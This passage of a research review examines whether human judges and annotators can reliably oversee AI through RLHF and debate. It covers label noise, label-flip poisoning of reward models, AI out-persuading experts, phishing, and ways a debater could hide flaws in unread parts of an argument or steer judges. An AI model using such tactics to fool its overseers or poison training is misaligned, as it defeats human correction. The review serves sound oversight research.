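Survey researchers have long known that wording changes answers. In a standard example given in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), people respond differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Questions about opinions are more sensitive to wording than questions about facts.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately changed the wording and display in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Their participants compared short routes taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. People could reasonably judge a route by the points it collected or by how close the driver's decisions came to the best possible ones. These standards can disagree, just as buying a lottery ticket may be a bad decision even if the ticket wins. A training algorithm has to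 assume that annotators use a particular standard, and it may learn the wrong goal if they use another. The researchers therefore tried to move people towards the standard that the algorithm assumed.

Displaying the relevant number beside each route clearly shifted people's choices, even though nobody told them to use it, in a test with about 40 people per condition. Teaching people a standard also shifted their choices, in a test with ten people per condition, but one of the two standards did not carry over to a new game.

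Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices significantly towards counting points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. Each condition had only nine people. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question meant to promote one standard significantly promoted a different one. Developers can use such methods to collect more consistent data, but they need to test what each wording does. Anyone else who controls the page could use them to influence the verdicts.

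The format of the question also affects experts' judgments. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers assess AI-written legal work at three intended levels of quality. When the lawyers chose between two pieces, they favoured the one meant to be better 67% of the time. When they scored pieces against a detailed checklist, the scores matched the intended order only 54% of the time, and scoring took more than twice as long. The researchers created the quality levels by varying the model's instructions, so the intended order may not always have been right.

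### Confident and long answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make models answer either assertively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. When the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves, they found that crowdworkers missed errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. Answers that people rated as more assertive also tended to get higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.68), although good answers may simply sound more assertive.

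The evidence on length is weaker. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the clinical answers people preferred were systematically longer, even when they were no safer. In *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese-language data, annotators tended to favour the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was large. Neither tendency was strong, and the order of the answers made no significant difference. But Shapira and colleagues calculated that training can amplify even a mild preference.

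### The same annotator on another day

Fatigue can show up as long runs of the same label. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators through successive batches. Their average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 identical labels to 1.7–1.9. For two of them, long runs became more common in the batches where agreement fell most steeply. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) reports signs of fatigue after an hour.

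Rested annotators also contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people rejudged 75 pairs of answers three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but the researchers considered the slight preferences too unstable to use when training and testing their reward model.

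Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for contradictions in two public datasets of human ratings. One annotator had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. When annotators rated the harmfulness of differently worded requests with the same meaning, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Some of these annotators may have had no settled opinion. Demographic and psychological traits poorly predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers cannot easily screen such people out in advance.

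The less consistent annotators also gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because someone who rates almost everything as very harmful has little room to be inconsistent. If the gap is real, pooling inconsistent ratings would make harmful requests look milder than they should.

### How many wrong labels can training absorb?

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, cite an estimate that 20–40% of the comparisons in real preference datasets are noisy. Training still works on such data because random errors weaken a preference without reversing it. Suppose a share p of judges prefer answer A to answer B, and a random fraction η of their labels flip. The share of labels that favour A is then

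(1 − η)p + η(1 − p).

If 90% of judges prefer A and 20% of the labels flip, 74% of the labels still favour A. A standard reward model that fits these labels sets the difference between the two answers' scores, called the margin, to the log-odds of that share. The flips therefore cut the margin by more than half, from about 2.2 to about 1.05, but A still scores higher. The usual accuracy check measures only whether the model ranks answers in the same order as a set of test labels, so it barely detects the smaller margin.

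Wu randomly flipped labels in a dataset of about 160,000 comparisons and trained two small reward models on it. Flipping 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's average margin, while the larger model's halved at 33%. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%.

With 30% of labels flipped, the smaller model ranked about 20% of test pairs differently from its uncorrupted version and relied more on length. These changes are more concerning than the halved margin alone. If every margin shrank by the same factor, the ranking would stay the same and developers could compensate by training harder against the reward.

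Wu then used the smaller reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, and had an uncorrupted reward model assess the picks. The more labels had been flipped, the less the selection improved the answers. With half the labels flipped, which leaves no information in them, selection was no better than picking at random. Every corrupted model still gave its own picks higher scores as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

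Other experiments also suggest that training tolerates a fair amount of random error. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports that ten extra percentage points of wrong labels lowered performance by less than ten points while the error rate was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points once the rate was above 40%. Wang and colleagues used reward models to select answers, and had another AI model compare these with ordinary answers from the same system. In one set-up, the selected answers won 80% of the time with no added flips in the training labels, 78% with 20% of labels flipped and 70% with 40%.

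Wang and colleagues' training method, which corrects for randomly flipped labels, raised the last figure to 73%. The method is derived on the assumption that each label is more likely to be right than wrong. Systematic errors break that assumption, so the method cannot correct them.

Annotators who click at random mostly add errors that training tolerates. Errors that follow a pattern are harder to handle. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels according to answer length, which created a bias towards short answers. Once 20% of the labels were flipped, one established method for handling noisy labels did worse than standard training.

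A dishonest annotator can choose which labels to falsify. *SAFER* (2025) cites work in which flipping 0.3% of labels was enough to manipulate a model when the attacker chose them well. But *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that attackers who add false comparisons to a fixed dataset may need a large number of them. The share of dishonest labels that training can safely tolerate depends on which labels are false and how the developers use them.

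### Why close calls matter

Wu also flipped 30% of the labels in two ways, reversing either the comparisons with the largest margins, where one answer was clearly better, or those with the smallest. Reversing the close comparisons nearly destroyed the reward signal, but most of it survived when the clear ones were reversed. The smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from its uncorrupted version after the close comparisons were reversed, compared with 23% after the clear ones were.

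Wu's explanation is that close calls contribute a disproportionate share of what the reward model learns. Clear comparisons are probably redundant, since a model can learn from many different pairs that a relevant answer beats an irrelevant one. If some of those labels are reversed, the remaining correct ones can outweigh them. Finer distinctions appear mainly in the close calls, so if all of those labels are reversed, little else in the data contradicts them.

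This explanation is not settled. Wang and colleagues show that standard training reacts most strongly to comparisons that the model ranks badly wrong. A clear comparison with a reversed label is one of these, so one would expect reversing the clear cases to do more damage. Wu's result comes from two small models and one dataset, so it needs replicating. If it holds, it is a problem for annotation, because people are least likely to repeat their slight preferences.

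### Checks at the annotator's desk

Repeating items shows whether an annotator's judgments are stable. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a good arrangement, in which annotators see some pairs again after a long delay with the two answers in reverse order. Hidden repeats can also reveal gradual changes in an annotator's standards. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled 80 items from research papers a second time, and kept 61 and 67 of their original labels. Even a small set of repeats can show which kinds of question produce unstable labels. But repeats can't reveal when an answer fools an annotator in the same way both times, because the two judgments will match.

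When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 19% of requests. They don't know whether such filtering produces a better reward model, so developers need to be careful about using it.

**Planted items** have answers that the developers already know. Hosking and colleagues included responses to a different question, and annotators rated them below the genuine response more than 97% of the time. These annotators were paying attention, yet crowdworkers in the same study missed factual errors in confident prose. Easy planted items therefore detect carelessness but show little about whether annotators can spot a plausible mistake. Developers also need to plant fluent, persuasive wrong answers, like those that misled the judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment, and measure how often annotators accept them.

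**Confirming the recorded choice** protects against faults in the interface. Showing annotators one answer and telling them that they chose it failed in Wu's study. A better page would show both answers in their original positions and mark the choice stored in the database, though Wu did not test this. Written reasons can also help. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, but in another 69 their reasons matched the answer they had originally chosen, so a reviewer who compared the reasons with the stored labels could have flagged up to 87 swaps.

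Developers can also train a reference reward model on labels they have verified. When Wu compared corrupted models with a clean one, a statistical test detected the corruption 64% of the time when 10% of labels were flipped, and every time when 20% were.

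## How well do people resist skilled persuasion and social engineering?

In text conversations, AI systems now change people's opinions more than champion debaters do. Field trials of training people to resist deception have mostly found small effects. A short warning does more, though it can also make people resist claims that are true. Most participants in this research were voters or office workers, who differ from judges in ways that sometimes make judges less vulnerable and sometimes more.

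### Champion debaters against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations in all. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on UK policy. They then exchanged messages with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the position again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, and the effects in the table are differences from that group.

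| Persuaders | Preparation and incentives | Effect on opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | No preparation; £10 for the top tenth | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues; prizes of up to £1,000 | 6.9 points |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers among 1,154 entrants in a four-round tournament; the same prizes, plus a bonus per conversation | 7.2 points |
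| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues and did about 8 hours of paid research; the same prizes and bonus | 8.3 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool; the same prizes and bonus | 9.7 points |
| AI held to human length and speed | Instructed to inform | About 10 points |
| AI without those limits | Instructed to inform | 13–14 points |

The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. A typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career. When the researchers estimated each person's effect separately, they found no more apparent wins over the AI than chance would produce.

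When a judge has to pick one of two sides, persuasion can have a larger effect than the average shift of 13 points suggests. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader. The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for that charity.

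Debaters could use the coaching tool to practise against the AI that had beaten them and to read its instructions. The tool also showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their effect on opinion rose by only 1 point, an increase that could be due to chance. The debaters were practising persuasion, and nobody tested whether the same practice would help people resist it.

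### Holding the AI to human length and speed

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words before coaching and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. In one condition, the AI had to roughly match the debaters' reply length and response time, and its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take about 1.7 points.

A developer who runs a debate can impose such limits but can't make the judge much cleverer. The limits removed the AI's lead over people, but it kept about 70% of its earlier effect. The experiment also imposed the limits on length and speed together, so it cannot show which one mattered. If the judge reads a finished transcript, the debaters' writing speed makes no difference, and only the length and the time allowed for reading can help. The limited AI also held longer conversations than the coached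 debaters, 6.4 turns against 4.7, so a protocol should cap the whole exchange as well as each message.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, report a result that seems to conflict with this one. An AI that argued against conspiracy theories participants believed lowered their belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. Telling the AI to be brief cut its words per conversation from 1,226 to 588 without detectably weakening the effect.

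The two results are compatible. The instruction to be brief cut the number of factual claims by about a third, while the limits in the political experiments cut it by two-thirds. If persuasion grows with the logarithm of the number of claims, which fits Hackenburg and colleagues' data well, the smaller cut should reduce persuasion by only about 1.5 points. Costello and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. A length limit probably has to be strict to have much effect.

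### Why more claims persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to the number of checkable claims it can fit into a conversation. The limits reduced that number from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the AI no longer had a significant advantage. The limits also lowered participants' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points, but lowered ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood by only 6 or 7. These ratings also fit the researchers' explanation.

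This evidence is mostly correlational, because the researchers never varied the number of claims on its own. Costello and colleagues provide firmer evidence that content matters. When they told their AI to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, its effect fell from 10.9 points to 3.8. Disguising its aim mattered much less, if at all. A single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a whole conversation.

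People can be right to change their minds when they hear more evidence, but participants in the political experiments could barely tell good evidence from bad. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). The total number of claims also predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

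Hackenburg and colleagues cannot say why more claims persuade. Each claim may add a little, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A long list is also more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds hard to resist. If that is the reason, a debater who makes many claims is searching for the argument that works on that judge, all within a single conversation. Whichever explanation is right, checking claims before the judge sees them would deal with false ones more directly than a word limit does, and 12 claims are easier to check than 37.

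### Covert and open argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that an AI has far less influence when it has to wait for its subject to come up. They assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose. The second used an ordinary chatbot for the same period, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert arguments moved opinion by 1 percentage point and the open conversation moved it by 21.

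The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that the persuasive power measured in studies has not appeared in the real world. Neither argument gives much reason to think judges are safe. Judging a debate is much closer to the open conversation than to the eight weeks of chat, because the judge has agreed to read arguments on a chosen question. The covert condition better represents an assistant that slips a slant into unrelated work, and the small effect is mildly reassuring about that case.

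The effect of persuasion fades, but usually too late to help a training process, which records the judge's verdict within minutes, while the effect is strongest. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36–42% of the effect remained after a month.

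### People who earn money for being right

Political opinions are an imperfect model for verdicts, because there is often no agreed right answer and participants lose nothing by changing their minds. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment closer to a judge's situation. The researchers paid people for correct answers in a quiz of ten two-option questions. Some people answered alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money by succeeding. The persuader argued for the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random for each question. The quiz takers knew that their partner's input might not be helpful, and they were not allowed to search the web.

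People who worked alone got 70% of the answers right. With advice from the AI, they got 82% right when it argued for the truth and 55% when it argued for the wrong answer. Human persuaders had a smaller effect, with accuracy of 78% and 62%. Averaged over honest and dishonest advice, people who talked to the AI scored about 69%, roughly the same as those who worked alone. In a second experiment with another model, DeepSeek v3, dishonest advice lowered accuracy by a similar amount.

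The AI did this with very little text, averaging 70 words per question, or about 31 per message. That is well below the length limit that reduced AI's persuasiveness to human level in the political experiments. A cap on length would not have protected people answering short factual questions that they could not look up.

Honest advice had one advantage in the quiz. It corrected about 40% of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong, while dishonest advice spoiled about 20% of those that would have been right. But people probably knew many of the right answers already, which would have made them harder to mislead.

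Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, removed that advantage by choosing conspiracy theories about which each participant was uncertain. An AI then argued for or against the theory. Over four experiments with 3,996 Americans, the AI substantially changed beliefs in both directions, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the AI as more informative when it promoted the theory. Judges in scalable oversight will often start out uncertain too. However, a later correction reversed the effect of the false arguments, which is encouraging for debate.

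Quiz takers also became warier with practice. Their compliance with the AI's wrong suggestions fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while compliance with its right ones did not fall significantly. Once people had stayed confident of a right answer while the AI argued for a wrong one, they followed its later suggestions 61% of the time, compared with 73% otherwise. Repeated contact with the same adviser may therefore help judges learn when to distrust it. During training, though, the adviser changes too, and it may lose the habits that helped judges recognise its bad advice.

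The quiz takers and voters in these experiments heard only one side, as in consultancy, whereas a debate judge hears two, so the measured rates may overstate how easily a debate judge would be persuaded. But the AI systems followed a prompt and had not been trained on these people's decisions, so the rates may understate what a trained debater could achieve without an opponent.

### Social engineering and phishing

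Social engineering means deceiving people into handing over information, money or access, so that the attacker does not have to break any technical defence. It exploits habits that usually serve people well, such as deferring to authority, acting faster when a deadline is close, feeling obliged to return a favour and trusting what looks familiar. An AI debater can claim expertise it lacks, and a time limit on the verdict creates urgency even if nobody intends it to. A judge who has worked with a helpful assistant for months may come to trust it as a familiar colleague.

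The largest body of field evidence concerns phishing, in which an attacker sends a message that looks legitimate to get the recipient to click a link or reveal a password. Many employers send harmless imitations and show a short training page to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month randomised trial of this method with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a US hospital system. Employees who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, only an error message.

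The trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered far more, as the least successful of the ten fooled 1.8% of recipients and the most successful fooled 30.8%. The hospital system also required annual security training, and employees who had completed it recently did no better than those whose training was long out of date.

More than half of the visits to the training page ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of users formally completed the material. Those who finished an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but this may be because more careful people were more likely to finish it.

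Earlier trials had conflicting results. Lain and colleagues (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed about 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that training pages may have done harm. In the group that saw the pages, 801 people clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 in the group that did not. A later experiment by the same team, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that training had a small benefit. But according to Ho and colleagues' summary, people who received training did no better than people who received only an email warning them of the consequences of failing again, so the benefit may have come from the reminder rather than the training content.

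*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much larger gain across 20 organisations, where the rate at which employees fell for the emails halved within six months. The baseline was a round of emails sent before the training. Nobody received the same email twice, so some of the drop could reflect easier emails later on. Success rates varied widely between emails in the hospital trial, so ruling this out would require a comparison with untrained people who receive the same emails.

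Judges should be harder to fool than employees targeted by phishing, because a judge knows that each item calls for a decision. An employee reads a deceptive email in the middle of other work and may not be thinking about deception. But phishing trials show that more people are fooled as varied attempts continue. In the hospital trial, 9.7% of employees clicked a phishing link in the first month, and 56% had clicked at least one by the eighth. During training, attempts to fool a judge can continue for far longer.

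### An adversary that learns from choices

People write phishing emails using their own ideas about what will work. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, showed that software can instead learn how to steer people from records of their choices alone. They trained one neural network to predict people's choices in simple laboratory tasks and a second to influence the first, then tested the second on real participants.

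In one task, people chose repeatedly between two options, and the adversary decided which choices would earn a reward. It had to make the same number of rewards available for each option, so neither was better overall. By controlling when the rewards were available, it still got people to choose the option it was targeting about 70% of the time. In the other two tasks, it led people to make more mistakes in a test of self-restraint and influenced how much money they entrusted to a partner.

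The tasks were artificial and gave participants no arguments to evaluate and little reason to suspect that anyone was steering them. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often a judge would accept a false claim. But it shows that a rule that looks fair can leave an adversary plenty of room to steer people. For instance, an equal word limit for both debaters still lets each choose what to say and when.

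The adversary also depended on data about people's choices. Training records contain similar data about judges, often a lot of it. Developers can reduce this risk by hiding judges' identities and individual histories from the debaters, though a debater can still learn from its rewards what works on judges in general.

### Warnings and inoculation

A warning that takes a few seconds works surprisingly well against political persuasion by AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that developers or users can instruct a language model to persuade, and that it may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in opinion by 48% (plausible range 37–60%), or about 2 points on average. Also telling participants which side the AI would argue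 for had no detectable further benefit. The warning did not significantly lower their trust in AI in general.

Most of these questions had no agreed right answer, so the experiments cannot show whether the warning made people more discerning or just more stubborn. In an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message saying that the AI was biased against the participant's party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. The AI was correcting a mistake, so the message left people less accurate than they would have been without it. Costello and colleagues detected no effect when they disclosed that their AI would try to change participants' minds about a conspiracy theory, though their comparison was too small to rule out a 28% reduction.

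Suppose a warning halved the influence of both honest and dishonest advice in the quiz. Accuracy would rise from 55% to about 63% on questions where the AI argued for the wrong answer, and fall from 82% to about 76% where it argued for the right one. Overall accuracy would barely change if the two kinds of question were equally common, but would fall from about 80% to 75% if the AI were honest nine times out of ten. Developers might accept that loss, because training reinforces any wrong answers that judges accept, but they should know they are making that trade-off.

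Inoculation is meant to make people more discerning. They see a weakened example of a manipulative technique and an explanation of how it works, so that they will recognise it later. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tested short inoculation videos in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*. In a field trial on YouTube, viewers became about 5% better at recognising the techniques. But Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed studies of games with the same purpose and found that players had mostly become more willing to call any item false, and were no better at telling true news from fake.

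Debate judges already know that each side wants to win, so a general warning may add little. Teaching them something specific, such as how to notice when a reply avoids the objection it is supposed to answer, might help more, but none of these experiments tested such teaching on judges.

### Choosing and training judges

Some people are consistently easier to fool than others. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 192,840 simulated phishing emails sent to staff at a US university. Of the employees who clicked on one email, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who had not clicked. Most of this persistence came from lasting differences between people, but the click and the training page that followed it also raised the chance of another click, by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Some training pages avoided this increase, especially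 those that explained how the email had played on emotions or told people how to report it.

If vulnerability is a stable trait, choosing judges carefully may achieve more than teaching them, but the hospital data suggest that selection has limits. Employees there clicked about once each, on average, over the eight months. If they had all been equally vulnerable, roughly 64% would have clicked at least once, which is not far above the actual 56%. Removing the most gullible people would still have left many whom the right email could fool. Liu and colleagues found wide variation among quiz takers, with some following the AI's suggestions 10% of the time and others always.

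Deciding which traits to select judges for is harder. Someone who never changes their mind resists every false argument but is useless as a judge. In an earlier experiment that Costello and colleagues reanalysed, people who scored higher on a test of open-mindedness changed their conspiracy beliefs more when the AI presented counter-evidence. Choosing judges for their resistance to persuasion could exclude those who respond best to good arguments. Education, age, religiosity and political party made no significant difference to the AI's effect on those beliefs, so background is not a reliable guide either.

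A better test would resemble the paid quiz. Candidates would judge questions with known answers while a capable AI argued for the right answer on some and the wrong answer on others. The developers would choose the people who could tell the honest arguments from the dishonest ones, then test them again with new questions and a newly trained AI. The second test is needed because a judge who has learned one system's habits may do no better against the next. Nobody has shown that people who pass such a test stay reliable once a model trains against their verdicts.

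Training judges should also work better than a page that employees close within ten seconds. Developers can pay judges to finish the material, let them practise on realistic cases and tell them which lies they accepted. The quiz takers grew warier within ten questions, which suggests that even brief practice can help. Judges also need an easy way to report suspicions without having to prove them. Lain and colleagues found that employees' pooled reports could quickly reveal a new phishing campaign, even though many individuals fell for it.

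The gains from better selection, training and warnings would have to be very large to protect a scheme by themselves. In the earlier example, only 1% of the model's answers were right. If these measures together halved the judges' 3% false positive rate, the share of approved answers that were wrong would fall only from about three-quarters to 60%. To reduce that share to 10%, judges would have to accept only about one in every 900 wrong answers.

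## How much can a judge take in and check?

A judge who reads 240 words a minute gets through 7,200 words in half an hour. That speed is realistic, since *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) allows 15 to 30 minutes for a story of about 5,000 words. But an argument can easily be too long to read in that time. Suppose a claim rests on four points, each of those rests on four more, and so on for five levels. The argument then has 4⁵ = 1,024 end points. At 50 words each, these alone take about three and a half hours to read, so in half an hour the judge reaches only 14% of them. A sixth level would quadruple the number of end points, and a judge given twice the time would then reach only 7%.

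Checking is slower than reading. If looking up a claim takes two minutes, the judge can check 15 in half an hour. At that rate, checking all 1,024 end points would take about 34 hours.

Mistakes can go unnoticed in any part of a text that the judge predictably leaves unread. If judges always read only the opening and the conclusion, the mistakes that survive training will collect in the middle, and an author with something to hide can put them there on purpose. At 400 words a page, a judge who reads the corrosion report from the beginning for half an hour stops at the end of page 18, just before the graph on page 19 that exposes the flaw.

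Judges can choose at random what to read, so that no part of an argument is a safe place to hide a flaw. This works well against careless work but badly against an argument with one decisive flaw. A judge who reads a random 14% of the end points has a 53% chance of seeing at least one of five flaws, but only a 14% chance of seeing a single one. In debate, the judge instead reads one path through the tree, here five statements, and relies on the opposing debater to choose a path that exposes a flaw.

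### Asking the model for help

A judge can also cover more material in the time available by asking an AI system to find and explain the relevant parts. Bowman and colleagues tested this on two tasks where they expected the model to do better than lay people but worse than experts. Participants could question a chat assistant however they liked. One task used multiple-choice exam questions, many on specialised subjects. The other used questions about 5,000-word stories and gave participants five minutes, enough time to read about a quarter of the story.

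| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four assisted people, votes pooled | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the assistant did better than people working alone or the model alone. The study was small, with four people per task and 100 questions in each condition. The researchers left out a fifth person in each group who did far better than the others without the assistant. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which is impossible when nobody knows it.

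Access to the model raised participants' average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%. When their pooled vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was wrong 19% of the time on the exam questions and 12% on the stories. Bowman and colleagues saw people accept plausible false claims that they had no way to check, and they did not consider the method reliable enough for high-stakes use.

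In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues examined the transcripts behind these scores. On the exam questions, participants did best when they asked the model nothing. They sent an average of 4.5 questions or messages in conversations that ended in a right answer, and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that people often answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not. The pattern fits this explanation but does not prove it, because hard questions would lead to longer conversations anyway.

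A rough calculation shows that the strategy could account for the whole gain. Suppose people knew 43% of the answers and guessed among the four options on the rest. They would score 57% alone, as the participants did. If, instead of guessing, they copied a model that was right on 57% of the remaining questions, they would score about 75%, again matching the participants, without evaluating anything the model said. The gain comes entirely from the person knowing things the model does not, and it disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

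The story task is better evidence that assistance can help people check. Nobody could have known the answers in advance, and Recchia and colleagues found no link in this task between conversation length and accuracy. Participants described asking the assistant for a quotation that contained the answer, then finding it in the text. Even when the assistant only paraphrased, it often mentioned a distinctive word that they could search for.

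### When research confirms a wrong answer

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions chosen to be too hard for lay people to answer from their own knowledge. In the preliminary experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. On their own they were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. They then discussed each question with GPT-3.5, which had got 75% of the questions right when asked directly.

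People who only talked to the model scored 69%, which was lower than the model's own score. Others first read two arguments by the model, one for each option, which amounts to a single-turn debate. They scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score or the first group's.

The opposing arguments did help when the model's original answer was wrong, which is when help matters most for supervision. In those cases, people who had read both arguments were more often right than people who had not. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The extended version of *Confirmation bias* also looks at the 72 cases in which someone reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the person had drawn out contradictions or pieced the answer together by questioning the model in several ways. In another 20, the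 model had changed its answer and argued for the right one throughout. Neither would be possible with a model that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving.

The main experiment gave people more time and access to the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the UK each answered 48 questions, earning $17.50 per question. For each question, they recorded how likely they thought each option was, then read an answer from GPT-4 with its reasoning. They knew that GPT-4 was usually right but sometimes wrong. They recorded their view again, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and gave a final verdict. Half also received a list of six research questions, written by GPT-4, for checking its answer.

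GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. The participants were right 73% of the time with the list of research questions and 74% without it. Over about 5,000 verdicts and 1,700 hours of research, they did no better than if they had agreed with GPT-4 every time.

Overall accuracy doesn't show how serious this would be in training, because a judge who always agreed with GPT-4 would score 75% while accepting every one of its wrong answers. Research needs to make the judge doubt those wrong answers. On average, participants instead became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was right.

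Their written explanations show how this happened. Many looked for something that contradicted GPT-4, found nothing and took that as support for its answer. One, who struggled to understand a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

A judge can reasonably become somewhat more confident after an unsuccessful search. Suppose 75% of the answers are right, and research exposes one in five of the wrong ones and never casts doubt on a right one. A judge who finds nothing should go from 75% confident to 79%. But the judge should reject the wrong answers that the research exposes, so average confidence in the wrong answers should fall to about 63%. A rise in that average suggests that people read too much into finding nothing, although some may have trusted GPT-4 too little at first.

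The list of research questions may have slightly lowered participants' scores. In the first wave of 67 participants, people who received it scored 72% and the others scored 74%, a statistically significant difference. The second wave showed no such difference. Experts looked at the lists for the twelve questions that GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A model trained specifically to criticise answers might do better.

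Ten other people answered the same questions using only web search, without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly all of them. The group is tiny and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, but the result suggests that seeing the answers pulled both strong and weak participants towards GPT-4's own score.

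Recchia and colleagues say that their null results apply only to the simple protocols they tested and reveal little about scalable oversight in general. They did not test multi-turn debates, and every question had only two options. Participants may have varied in effort, and the advice they received was mediocre. The bias may also be weaker when evaluation is easier, for instance because the judges are experts.

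### Automation bias and confirmation bias

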